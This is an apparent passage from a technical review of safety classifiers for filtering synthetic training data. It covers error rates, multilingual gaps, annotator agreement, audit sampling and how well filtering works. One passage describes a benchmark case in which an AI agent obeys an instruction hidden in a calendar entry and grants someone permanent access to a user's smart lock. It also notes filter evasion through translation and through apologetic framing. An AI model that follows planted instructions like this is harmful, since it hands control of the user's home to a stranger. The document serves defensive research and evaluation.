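Abdelnasser and colleagues give figures by category for Arabic. They took 1,440 replies from three Arabic language models, 120 for each of 11 MLCommons hazards and 120 for other harmful requests. Two experts labelled each reply, and a third settled disagreements. Qwen3Guard got 84.7% of the replies right when its "controversial" verdicts counted as unsafe. Llama Guard 4 got 65.3% right, and PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, got 59.0%. A program that labelled everything safe would have scored 57.6%.

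The table below shows how often Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged a safe reply in each category, calculated from the published accuracy and recall figures. The categories with the highest rates come first.

| Category of the request | Qwen3Guard false-unsafe rate | Qwen3Guard false-safe rate | Llama Guard 4 false-safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 36% | 12% | 61% |
| Sex-related crimes | 31% | 0% | 88% |
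| Hate | 28% | 10% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 27% | 11% | 69% |
| Privacy | 21% | 8% | 88% |
| Violent crimes | 17% | 17% | 80% |
| Nonviolent crimes | 11% | 9% | 81% |
| Others | 11% | 4% | 82% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 9% | 13% | 67% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 8% | 8% | 77% |
| Intellectual property | 6% | 17% | 58% |
| Defamation | 1% | 19% | 84% |
| All | 18% | 11% | 77% |

Qwen3Guard missed the most harm in defamation, intellectual property and violent crimes. The first two fit the earlier point that some categories depend on facts outside the text, such as whether an accusation is true. In the sexual categories and hate, it caught most of the harm but also flagged more than a quarter of the safe replies. Its accuracy on child sexual exploitation was 70.8%, lower than the 72.5% it would have scored by labeling every reply safe.

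Every request in the set was harmful, so a safe reply was usually a refusal, a warning or harmless general information, which developers want in safety training data. A filter that raised these false alarms would remove a much larger share of the good answers on sexual abuse than of those on fraud.

Each category had only 33 to 69 unsafe replies, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance. For example, the measured rate for defamation is 19%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%.

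The overall rates also may not hold for the full dataset, because Abdelnasser and colleagues oversampled flagged replies to get enough unsafe ones. At least one guard model had flagged about half of the sample, while Qwen3Guard flagged only 11% of the full set of 148,860 replies. Harmful replies that every guard model missed are therefore underrepresented in the sample. Suppose that 50 of Qwen3Guard's 67 misses came from the unflagged half, and that this half represents 88% of all replies. Weighting the sample accordingly would raise the false-safe rate from 11% to about 41% and lower the false-unsafe rate from 18% to about 3%. The 50 is a guess, but the example shows how much error rates can differ between an enriched sample and the full dataset. Comparisons between guard models are more reliable, because the sampling affects all of them in much the same way.

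GuardZoo also reports weak results in some of the same categories. Mo and colleagues grouped their 15 categories into five areas and scored a retrained 8-billion-parameter model on each. Its average F1 was lowest, at 74%, in the social area, which combines hate and harassment, political controversy, misinformation and adult content. It was 78% for physical harm and between 81% and 83% for the other three. They also trained a separate specialist model for each area, expecting that a model with fewer rules to learn would apply them better. For the actions of AI agents, specializing raised the smallest model's score from 81% to 94%. In the social area, the smallest model gained less than two points, and the larger specialists did slightly worse than the general models. This suggests that hate and misinformation are hard to classify more because the judgements themselves are difficult than because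 a model has to handle many categories. The web-page classifiers from Mendu and colleagues also did badly on hate and violence, so the evidence of classifier error is most consistent for hate.

### Weaker languages and dialects

Llama Guard 4 caught only 143 of the 610 unsafe Arabic replies, although Meta trained it on multilingual data. It wrongly flagged only about 4% of the safe replies, so a lower threshold might have caught more of the unsafe ones. PolyGuard caught 41 of the 610. Its developers made its multilingual training data by machine-translating an English dataset, and Abdelnasser and colleagues argue that a classifier learns little from such data about how Arabic speakers hint at subjects such as mental health, religion and honour. This may partly explain the low score, but they did not test it, and Qwen3Guard caught 55 of the 60 unsafe Arabic replies about self-harm.

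Neither result shows how much worse the models are in Arabic than in English, because nobody tested them on the same replies in both languages. Translation can also make a test too easy, because a translation model may refuse to translate the worst prompts. An earlier Arabic test set lost some of its harmful examples this way. Abdelnasser and colleagues checked for refusals when they translated their prompts into regional dialects. They found 157 and recovered all but two by retrying or switching models.

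Dialects are harder to assess. The benchmark has each prompt in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, but the models replied in standard Arabic 98.5% of the time, whatever variety the prompt was in. Only 22 of the 1,440 labelled replies were in a dialect, too few to measure a guard model's accuracy on them. When prompts to the general model Qwen 3.8 changed from standard to Moroccan Arabic, Llama Guard 4 flagged more of its replies (3.0%, up from 0.3%), while PolyGuard flagged fewer (0.5%, down from 1.0%). Without human labels for those replies, it is impossible to tell how much of either change came from Qwen and how much from the classifier.

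A classifier can also make the opposite error and flag harmless text because it is in an unfamiliar language. This can happen if a language appears in the training data mostly in attacks, where users translate harmful requests to get past a filter. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes guarding against this by including all 46 of its languages in both the safe and the unsafe training examples. A developer filtering data in several languages can check for the problem by comparing how often the classifier flags the same harmless examples in each language.

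### How far classifiers disagree

Qwen3Guard flagged 19.8% of Karnak 1's replies, Llama Guard 4 flagged 8.8%, and PolyGuard flagged 0.8%. PolyGuard ranked Karnak as the safest of the three models tested, while the other two guard models ranked it as the least safe.

Abdelnasser and colleagues tried to settle such disagreements with a majority vote. The vote caught only 28.5% of the unsafe replies, against 89.0% for Qwen3Guard alone, because the two weaker models kept outvoting it. The earlier calculation, in which a majority of three judges beat a single judge, assumed all three were equally good. A developer should therefore test each classifier on its own before giving it a vote.

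Commercial models also disagree with each other. To label GuardZoo, Mo and colleagues first asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku whether each example was safe and, if not, which categories it violated. All three gave the same answer for 20,133 of the 32,460 examples, or 62%. In many of the other 38%, they probably disagreed about categories rather than safety, since more than a third of the unsafe examples ended up with two or more categories.

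In *No Safe Dose*, one of the four image classifiers accounted for most of the gap between 1.21% and 12.76%. The study ran all four on 7.94 million synthetic training images, 1.5 million real photographs, and 10,000 images that a newly trained model produced from mostly adversarial prompts.

| Judge | Synthetic training images flagged | Real photographs flagged | New model's images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
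| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% | 16.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | 1.07% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.43% | 1.18% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 12.76% | 3.38% | 9.2% |

*No Safe Dose* doesn't explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged so many of the training images. A stricter threshold can't fully explain it, because Llama Guard 3 would then have flagged more images than ShieldGemma in every column, and it flagged only about half as many of the new model's images. Something specific to the training images seems to have triggered the flags. Those images came from three public collections made with the image generators FLUX and Midjourney. A style or subject common in those collections could be the cause, but that is speculation.

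The judges seldom agreed on which images were bad. LlavaGuard passed 7.85 million images, and at least one other judge flagged 1.15 million of those. In 93% of these cases, only one of the other three flagged the image. Keeping only the images that all four judges passed would remove nearly 15% of those LlavaGuard passed, mostly because of flags from Llama Guard 3.

With such differences, the share of a dataset that a classifier flags is a poor estimate of how much of it is unsafe. If a developer knows both error rates, a formula corrects the estimate:

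unsafe share = (flagged share − false-unsafe rate) / (1 − false-safe rate − false-unsafe rate)

In the example of a million texts, the classifier flagged 2.88%, so the formula gives (2.88 − 2) / (100 − 10 − 2), or 1%, which is correct. If the developer had measured the false-unsafe rate as 2.5% instead of 2%, the formula would have given 0.43%. When harmful texts are rare, a small error in the false-unsafe rate can cause a large relative error in the estimate of their share.

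Classifiers can agree on rankings even when their absolute figures differ. All four image judges ranked the models trained on more contaminated data as less safe, though their figures differed by a factor of two. A change in the flagged share can therefore help a developer tell whether a new prompt template has made a generator's output worse, provided that the classifier, policy and threshold stay the same. PolyGuard's odd ranking of Karnak is a reason to check the result with a second classifier.

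### Quotation, fiction and speakers' identities

Mendu and colleagues found false alarms on news reports, and similar ones can occur in synthetic data, such as when a generated history lesson quotes a propaganda leaflet. Fiction is harder because no simple rule covers it. In one GuardZoo example, a user asks for the next part of a story about a hypnotist who takes control of a teenage girl on stage, and the reply supplies it. The annotators reasonably labelled this as child abuse and two other violations, since a fictional setting doesn't excuse sexualising a child. Most policies would accept a story about a bank robbery with just as much coercion. A classifier would miss the hypnotist story if it learned to pass all fiction, but would delete the robbery story if it learned to ignore the fictional setting.

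The right label for a reclaimed slur can depend on who is speaking. A gay character may jokingly use an old insult for himself, and a stranger may shout the same words at him. C4's word list and Perspective both did badly on language by or about minorities. Guard models should do better because they read the whole text, but neither GuardZoo nor the Arabic benchmark reports separate scores for reclaimed slurs. Some labels used to train and test classifiers also conflate insults with hate. When Abdelnasser and colleagues merged older datasets, they mapped one dataset's "insult" label to hate, although the MLCommons definition of hate requires an attack on a sensitive characteristic. A synthetic data pipeline can partly fix the speaker problem by giving the classifier the persona description it used for the speaker.

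### Coded language and long texts

Coded language causes misses instead of false alarms. A speaker can replace a slur with a number or a drug with an emoji, or can ask for something in words that are harmless on their face. The closest test in these benchmarks uses instructions hidden in unexpected places. In one GuardZoo example, an AI agent opens a calendar entry for a doctor's appointment, finds an instruction to give somebody permanent access to the user's smart lock, and follows it. Nothing in the exchange is rude, violent or sexual, and the agent's explanation sounds helpful. The general 8-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 83% on such cases after retraining, so a classifier can learn to recognise them if the training data includes enough examples. However, a good score on an old benchmark is little evidence that a classifier will catch codes invented after its training data was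 collected.

Long texts are harder to filter. A generated novel might have one paragraph of usable instructions for a crime and 200 pages of harmless dialogue. A classifier that judges the whole book at once may miss that paragraph, so a developer might split each text into passages and remove the text if any passage is flagged. With 20 passages and a false-unsafe rate of 2% for each, a wholly safe text has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of being kept if the errors are independent, so the filter would remove a third of the safe texts. To reduce that loss to 2%, the developer would need a false-unsafe rate of 0.1% per passage, and in the earlier table of thresholds this setting missed 40% of the unsafe ones. The actual loss of safe texts would be smaller, because passages from one text resemble each other and their errors tend to coincide. The developer could also remove only the flagged passage if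 the rest still makes sense.

### Apologies and other surface cues

A text's wording may also affect how a classifier rates its safety. Many refusals begin with an apology, so a model trained on thousands of them can learn to associate apologising with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Combining several judges reduced the effect but did not remove it.

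Their judges were comparing texts, whereas a filter usually judges one text at a time, so the effect on a filter could be smaller. The risk still matters for synthetic data because safety-trained generators often apologise. A reply may open like a refusal, with "I'm sorry, I can't recommend this", and then give the harmful instructions anyway. Qwen3Guard can label refusals as well as unsafe text, but in the Arabic sample it correctly judged whether a reply was a refusal only 72.6% of the time, compared with 84.7% for whether it was safe. A developer can easily test for this problem by adding an apology to the start of a few hundred known harmful replies and counting how many verdicts change.

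### When the generator and the classifier come from one family

Developers often use a generator and a classifier from the same company, as with Llama 3 and Llama Guard 2 for *Magpie*. The two models may share most of their pre-training data, and the company may have applied the same standard of acceptable text in training both. If that standard overlooks some kind of toxic text, the generator will sometimes write it and the classifier will pass it.

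A second classifier helps less when it misses the same examples as the first. Suppose a developer adds one to the million-example filter, and each classifier misses 10% of the 10,000 unsafe examples. If their misses are independent, 100 unsafe examples get past both. If half of each classifier's misses are shared with the other, at least 500 do.

The Arabic benchmark contains two indirect tests of whether models judge replies from related models more leniently. In the first, Abdelnasser and colleagues had three ordinary language models sort replies into refusals and safe, controversial or unsafe answers. Each model judged its own replies and those of the other two.

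| Judge | ALLaM 2's replies | Fanar 2's replies | Karnak 1's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 57.3% right | 52.5% right | 44.0% right |
| Fanar 2 | 37.1% right | 38.3% right | 65.6% right |
| Karnak 1 | 62.1% right | 57.5% right | 58.3% right |

After adjusting for how accurate each judge is overall and how easy each model's replies are to judge, ALLaM was about 6 points more accurate than expected on its own replies, while Fanar was about 6 points less accurate and Karnak about 4 points less. If models generally missed their own faults, all three should have done worse. The scores count every kind of mistake, so a judge could lose points for judging its own replies too harshly as well as too leniently.

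The second test uses a real guard model, Qwen3Guard, and a generator from the same family, Qwen 3.8, both made by Alibaba. Across the six varieties of Arabic, Qwen3Guard flagged an average of 2.6% of Qwen 3.8's replies and Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.1%, a ratio of about 2.3. For the three Arabic models, the ratio was between about 2.3 and 3.4. Qwen3Guard was therefore at the lenient end of its usual range with Qwen 3.8, but not outside it. Qwen 3.8's replies have no human labels, so these figures could easily fail to reveal a small blind spot.

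Neither test finds a strong effect, but neither was designed to look for one. A proper experiment would collect unsafe text from several generators, have people label it, and compare how much each classifier misses in text from its own model family and in text from other families. Until someone does this for the models in a given pipeline, using a classifier from a different developer is an easy precaution, as long as it also performs well. Replacing Qwen3Guard with PolyGuard just to use a different developer's classifier would have meant missing 93% of the unsafe Arabic replies instead of 11%.

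## How does the filter compare with human review?

A classifier's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the people who labelled the test. If those people also disagree with one another, a classifier that matches 85% of their labels could be about as good as a careful reader. Comparing a filter with human review therefore requires measuring both how often people agree with each other and how often the classifier agrees with them. Based on published figures, the best guard models now appear to match human labels about as well as a single annotator does, while the weakest appear to do little better than chance.

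### Agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts that get the same label from both readers. It looks high when nearly everything is safe, because two people who hardly read the texts would still agree on most of them. Suppose two readers label the same 100 generated conversations:

| | Reader B: safe | Reader B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
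| Reader A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 conversations. But if each had picked ten conversations at random to call unsafe, they would still have agreed on about 82 (81 safe and one unsafe). Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If each reader had called half of the conversations unsafe and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, works for three or more readers.

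In most safety test sets, close to half the examples are unsafe, while ordinary synthetic data is nearly all safe. The same readers could therefore get a much lower kappa on a developer's own dataset than on a test set, even if they worked just as carefully.

### How often people agree with each other

Crowd workers labelled two widely used safety datasets. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), about 70 people judged a model's answers to provocative questions. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) recruited workers through the website Prolific, kept those who matched the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task, and had three of them judge each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs. A team of 12 annotators labelled the data for *AEGIS* (2024) and its successor *AEGIS2.0*, which gave its team regular training and audits.

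| Source | Annotators | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | crowd workers | question and answer together | 81.7% |
| Rao and colleagues | crowd workers | whether the prompt is harmful | Fleiss' kappa 0.55 |
| Rao and colleagues | crowd workers | whether the response is harmful | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
| Rao and colleagues | crowd workers | whether the response is a refusal | Fleiss' kappa 0.72 |
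| *AEGIS* and *AEGIS2.0* | team of 12 | whole conversation | about 74% |

The percentages have to be converted before they can be compared with the kappas. The workers in *BeaverTails* called 55% of the pairs unsafe, which makes chance agreement about 51%, so 81.7% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.63. On a balanced dataset, 74% agreement about safe or unsafe would give a kappa of 0.48. However, the two AEGIS papers don't define their measure of agreement. If it also required agreement on the hazard category, 74% would be a stronger result than that kappa suggests. The figures therefore don't show whether a trained team agrees more than crowd workers do, and they don't measure agreement among clinicians or lawyers.

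Clear instructions seem to help human reviewers agree. Ji and colleagues first asked workers for an overall safety verdict and rankings in a single step. In the first two weeks, the workers and the researchers disagreed so often that much of the ranking data was unusable. They argued about whether a factually wrong answer counts as harmful, and about subjects such as gun control. The researchers then had workers check each of 14 harm categories before giving a verdict, and agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Even so, workers agreed only 61% of the time when ranking answers by harmlessness. Severity grades from people will therefore probably be noisier than plain safety verdicts.

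The instructions may also explain why refusals got the highest kappa in *WildGuard*. They listed three kinds of response that count as refusals and six that don't, but their definition of harm included anything harmful "by common sense", even if it fitted no category.

Two teams can also disagree because they have opposite instructions. Workers for *BeaverTails* had to consider the question when judging the answer, while workers for *WildGuard* had to judge the response without letting the prompt affect them. The earlier reply "About two tablespoons, mixed into the food", given to someone who wants to poison a dog, is unsafe under the *BeaverTails* rule but looks harmless under the *WildGuard* rule.

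### How often classifiers agree with people

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label their synthetic training data and had workers check 500 items. GPT-4 matched the workers' majority vote on 92% of the prompt labels, 82% of the response labels and 95% of the refusal labels. Harmful responses were the hardest to judge for both GPT-4 and the workers.

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher kappa of 0.86 between GPT-4o and human graders on 1,716 answers from 22 models, but this figure is now mainly of historical interest. The human graders were five of the paper's authors, who applied the same scoring rules as GPT-4o. The task was also easier than spotting toxic text, because every prompt was risky and graders mainly had to judge whether the model had refused. Each person graded different answers, so there is no figure for how well the human graders agreed with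 each other.

The Arabic benchmark from Abdelnasser and colleagues gives a more recent comparison with expert labels. The kappas below follow from the published accuracy and recall figures.

| Guard model | Agreement with the experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 0.21 |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 0.05 |

PolyGuard's kappa is almost zero despite its 59% score, because it labeled nearly everything safe and most of the replies were safe. Qwen3Guard's kappa of 0.69 is higher than the 0.50 among the workers who judged responses for *WildGuard*, but this doesn't show that it is better than a person, partly because the texts and the policies differ.

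The comparison also favours the model because its labels were compared with a majority vote, while the workers' labels were compared with each other. Suppose annotators each give the right label 85% of the time and make independent mistakes. Two of them will agree on about 75% of texts. A majority vote of three is right about 94% of the time, so one more annotator will match that vote on about 81% of texts. A model that matches the vote on 82%, as GPT-4 did for responses, would then do about as well as a single annotator, even though 82% looks much better than the 75% agreement between two annotators. A fairer test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the model better matches the vote of the rest.

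Agreement also depends on which model generated the data. Ji and colleagues had people, GPT-4 and their own classifier judge answers from four language models. The three judges agreed more on answers from the two models with better safety training, which were mostly safe, than on answers from the other two, which were often harmful. Agreement measured on a safety-trained model's output may therefore overstate agreement on an uncensored model's output.

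### When the human label may be wrong

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports its developers' review of 1,420 apparent failures by their classifier on English benchmarks. They judged the benchmark label wrong in 731 cases and the model wrong in 648, and left 41 undecided. They attributed 77% of the apparent misses to wrong labels, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. They considered prompts such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" wrongly labelled as harmful. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's false-safe rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

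They suggest that cautious annotators mark borderline prompts as harmful. This is plausible because one of the seven benchmarks was the *WildGuard* test set, whose annotators had the common-sense catch-all. If annotators generally do this, published false-safe rates are too high and published false-unsafe rates are about right.

However, the developers were judging their own model by their own policy, which had also guided the generation of the model's training data, so the model and its reviewers would tend to agree. They also reviewed only the verdicts that disagreed with the benchmark's labels, which could remove errors from the count but never add them. If a benchmark wrongly labels a joke as harmful and the model also flags it, the verdict counts as a success, and only a review of all the verdicts would reveal it as a false alarm. The paper also gives the larger model's uncorrected false-safe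 rate as 7.7% in one table and 9.6% in another. More convincing evidence would come from outside reviewers who read a random sample of all the prompts without knowing the model's verdicts.

A classifier can also match the labels for the wrong reason. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined tests in which a model judges whether a request is safe given a photograph. In one test, the unsafe photographs tended to be larger files. A rule based only on file size got 82.3% of the labels right, equalling or beating six of seven commercial models. On a corrected version of the test, the rule did no better than chance.

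Text datasets could have similar giveaways. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh and colleagues used Mistral 7B for most responses but had Gemma 2 write 5,200 extra refusals. A classifier trained on this data could learn to recognise Gemma's style and label it safe. Nobody has shown that this happened. A developer can easily check for such shortcuts by training a very simple classifier on features such as text length or the name of the generator, and seeing how many of the human labels it predicts.

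### When people disagree for good reasons

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, dispute that there is one right answer against which a label can be called wrong. They argue that people's backgrounds shape what they consider safe, and that averaging away the differences loses information. Most datasets have three to five raters per conversation. For this one, 123 Americans, recruited across age and ethnic groups, each rated the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into bad replies.

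Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters, including people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Among the remaining 104, ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by one measure, while White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least by two others.

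A small panel can hide such differences. Suppose 104 people read a generated joke that uses an ethnic stereotype, and 23 of them belong to the group it mocks. If 18 of those 23 and 5 of the other 81 call it unsafe, only 22% of all readers object, but 78% of the targeted group do. A majority of three readers drawn at random from the 104 would call the joke unsafe only about one time in eight, so the dataset would very likely record it as safe. A classifier trained on that label would learn to pass similar jokes.

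*HaloGuard* would probably treat such an objection as a mislabel if its policy allows the joke. Whether that is right depends on the source of the disagreement. A reader who overlooks a plain rule against ethnic stereotypes has made a mistake. But if the policy leaves the matter to common sense, the readers are expressing different values, and the developer has to decide whose objections should count. Keeping every rater's vote makes that decision visible. A developer could, for example, drop any text that half of the targeted group finds unsafe. The synthetic dataset would lose little, because the generator can write a replacement.

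### The case for subject experts

A majority of reviewers can be wrong about a fact. The instructions for *BeaverTails* include an example in which someone asks whether it is safe to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt, and the reply says yes, as long as other sources of salt are controlled. The instructions label this reply unsafe on the grounds that it contains a scientific error. But 4,000 milligrams is four grams, and the World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than five grams of salt a day, so the reply looks reasonable. Whoever wrote the instructions may have confused salt with sodium. Seventy people following them would have agreed on the wrong label, and a high agreement rate would not have revealed the mistake.

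Expert help probably matters most for self-harm content. In *BeaverTails*, the category can include discussions of suicidal thoughts or plans. Clinicians routinely ask patients about these, so a strict reading could put a good supportive conversation in the same category as encouragement. A lay reader could also make the opposite mistake and see kindness in a generated reply that praises someone's willpower for skipping meals, where a specialist in eating disorders would see encouragement of an illness.

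There are too few clinicians to read a whole dataset, and they may disagree. Their time is better spent writing the self-harm policy and labelling a few hundred difficult examples, which the developer can use to test the classifier and the ordinary annotators.

### Cost, consistency and strain

Rao and colleagues paid their workers $4,305 in total, at an average of $17.78 an hour. For that they got three judgements on each of the 1,725 test items and the 500 audited ones, or 6,675 judgements, so each cost at most about 65 cents and took a little over two minutes. (The paper also gives a rate of $2.50 an item, which doesn't fit the total if every worker received it.)

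One reading of a million synthetic examples at 65 cents each would cost about $650,000 and take 18 people a year of full-time work. Three readings would triple both figures. At the $7.02 to $9.09 an hour that Ji and colleagues paid in Beijing, a single reading would cost between $250,000 and $330,000 if people worked at the same speed. Classifying a million 500-token conversations could cost between $10 and $5,000 at the model prices quoted earlier.

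Classifiers are also more consistent. With fixed weights, a fixed prompt and no random sampling, a model should give the same text essentially the same score every time, while people get tired and interpret rules differently as they go along. To limit this in *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh and colleagues had team leaders recheck 15 out of every 100 completed items two or three times a week. They also gave annotators group training at least every two weeks and a full working day between batches to correct their own labels. But a classifier that doesn't recognise a certain kind of threat will miss every copy of it in the dataset, whereas a person who misses one because they are tired may catch the others.

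The strain on reviewers is harder to measure, but the datasets show how much harmful text they read. About 70 workers made 333,963 judgements for *BeaverTails* and labelled 55% of the pairs unsafe. On average, each person read about 4,800 pairs and found about 2,600 of them harmful, with subjects including child abuse, animal torture and suicide. The 12 annotators for *AEGIS2.0* averaged more than 7,200 judgements each.

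Developers take some precautions to protect reviewers. Rao and colleagues warned workers about offensive content before they accepted the job, and Mo and colleagues mention access controls and attention to annotators' wellbeing. A filter can reduce reviewers' exposure to harmful content much further, depending on which texts the developer still sends to them. In the earlier example of a million texts with 1% unsafe, someone who reads 1,000 flagged texts will see about 310 harmful ones, compared with about one in 1,000 kept texts.

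### Sending only the disputed examples to people

Models and people can share the work, as they did in labelling GuardZoo, the benchmark from Mo and colleagues. When the three commercial models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, as they did for 20,133 examples, the researchers accepted the label. Human annotators labelled the other 12,327, using strict definitions and standard examples of each category. At 65 cents a judgement, one judgement on each disputed example would cost about $8,000, compared with $21,000 for one on every example.

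Leaving unanimous labels unreviewed saves human work, but it relies on those labels being right. The three models may all make the same mistake, and no person would catch it. If 3% of GuardZoo's unanimous labels were wrong, the benchmark would contain about 600 errors and would penalise any guard model that got those examples right. Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as human-annotated, but models alone decided 62% of its labels, so a high score partly reflects agreement with Gemini, GPT and Claude.

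Unanimous errors matter even more in a filter. If all three classifiers mark as safe 2% of the 10,000 unsafe texts in the earlier example of a million texts, 200 get through, and people who review only the disputed cases will not find them.

The disputed examples are likely to be the ones that people also find hard to judge, so a single annotator's verdict is least reliable where this design depends on it. Having several people read each disputed example would help, and would still cost less than having several people read everything.

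Rao and colleagues reversed the order for their test set. Three people labelled each item, then GPT-4 labelled it, and the researchers reread the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the majority. This catches careless human labels, but it also misses errors that GPT-4 shares with the human majority.

The remedy in both cases is to have people read a random sample of the examples on which everyone agreed. If a developer rechecked 300 of GuardZoo's unanimous labels and found six wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, or about 400 labels in all. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 870, but the estimate would be good enough to decide whether the rest need rereading.

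### How many kept examples to read

The same kind of sample can test a finished filter. The developer draws kept examples at random, has people read them, and counts the unsafe ones. If the true share of unsafe examples is p, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

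If reviewers find no unsafe examples among 3,000, the 95% upper bound on the residual rate is about 0.1%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 clean examples. At the rates per judgement in *WildGuard*, reviewing 3,000 examples would take about 110 hours and cost $1,900, and reviewing 30,000 would take about 1,100 hours and cost $19,000.

The bound rises quickly if the readers find anything.

| Unsafe examples found in 3,000 | 95% upper bound on the residual rate |
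|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

If a filter's true residual rate is 0.1%, an audit of this size will usually fail to demonstrate it. The readers will find three unsafe examples on average, and the chance of finding none is only 5%. The true rate has to be around 0.01% for the chance of a clean sample to reach about three in four. A developer who has to demonstrate a rate of 0.1% therefore needs either a filter with a much lower true rate or a much larger audit.

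The bound applies to the dataset as a whole, so the rate of toxic content within one subject could be higher. If conversations about self-harm make up 1% of the kept data, a sample of 3,000 will include only about 30 of them. Even if all 30 are clean, the upper bound for that subject is nearly 10%. A developer who is worried about self-harm should draw a separate sample from those conversations.

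Readers' mistakes also affect the result. If they miss a fifth of the unsafe examples, finding none in a sample of 3,000 gives a bound of about 0.125% instead of 0.1%. Mixing known unsafe examples into the sample shows how many they miss. False alarms can distort the result more, because a reader who wrongly marks 1% of safe texts will report about 30 unsafe examples in a sample that may contain none. A second person should therefore check every example marked unsafe. Because people often disagree about safety labels, the audit report should also include the disputed examples.

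A smaller sample of removed texts is enough to estimate the filter's precision. In the running example, the classifier flagged 28,800 texts, and reading 300 of them would be enough to estimate its precision as 31%, give or take five points. That implies about 9,000 of the flagged texts were unsafe. If a sample of 3,000 kept texts contains no unsafe ones, at most about 970 unsafe texts remain in the kept set. The filter has then missed no more than about 970 of 9,970 unsafe texts, a false-safe rate of roughly 10% or less. This estimate requires reading 3,300 texts instead of a million.

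## Does filtering make the trained model safer, and what does it cost?

To find out whether filtering makes a model safer, researchers train the same model on filtered and unfiltered data and compare the results. Auditing the dataset only shows how much unsafe text is left in it. These comparisons are expensive, and the best-controlled ones have used images or web pages instead of synthetic text. They suggest that filtering is fairly good at keeping a model from learning specific content, such as what nudity looks like or how a particular virus mutates, but does much less to teach it to refuse harmful requests. In one experiment, deleting every questionable page made the model easier to attack.

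### Image models trained on more and less unsafe data

*No Safe Dose* provides the cleanest comparison. It trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator several times and changed only the training set. It started with 7.94 million synthetic images from other generators, 1.21% of which a safety classifier had flagged. One version of the training set left out the flagged images, and two others duplicated them until they made up 5% and 9.6% of the data. After 100,000 training steps, each model generated 1,000 images from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

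| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.21% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Filtering made no difference for harmless prompts. For adversarial prompts, removing the flagged images from the original dataset cut unsafe outputs by about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.3%. The filtered model was rated safest by all four classifiers used to evaluate the outputs. A second training run with a different random seed gave nearly the same figures.

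The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 flagged images into a dataset of one million images instead of eight million, the overall unsafe rate rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Part of the reason could be that every model saw 25.6 million images in training, counting repeats, so a model with a smaller dataset saw each unsafe image more often. To test this, the researchers trained a model for twice as long on data that was 0.6% unsafe. The unsafe rate hardly moved (18.4% to 18.8%), although the model saw each unsafe image twice as often. A developer who can't find all the unsafe examples may therefore still benefit from adding safe ones, at least in a dataset of this kind.

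Filtering barely reduced image quality. On a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, the model trained on the original data scored 27.9 and the one trained on the filtered data scored 28.1 (lower is better).

The benefit of filtering varied a lot between categories. Training on the original data raised the unsafe rate by 4.1 points. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of that increase, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. The amount of unsafe training data had no clear connection to how often models generated hateful or self-harm images. The researchers suggest that a model has to see nudity to draw it well, but that context determines whether a scene is humiliating.

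### Why the fully filtered model still makes unsafe images

Unsafe images that the classifier missed probably explain only a few percentage points of the remaining 16.6% rate of unsafe outputs. When the researchers trained a model only on images that all four of their classifiers passed, 13.6% of its outputs were still unsafe.

Synthetic images didn't cause the problem either. A model trained on 1.5 million real web photographs, filtered with the original classifier, did worse, at 23.1%.

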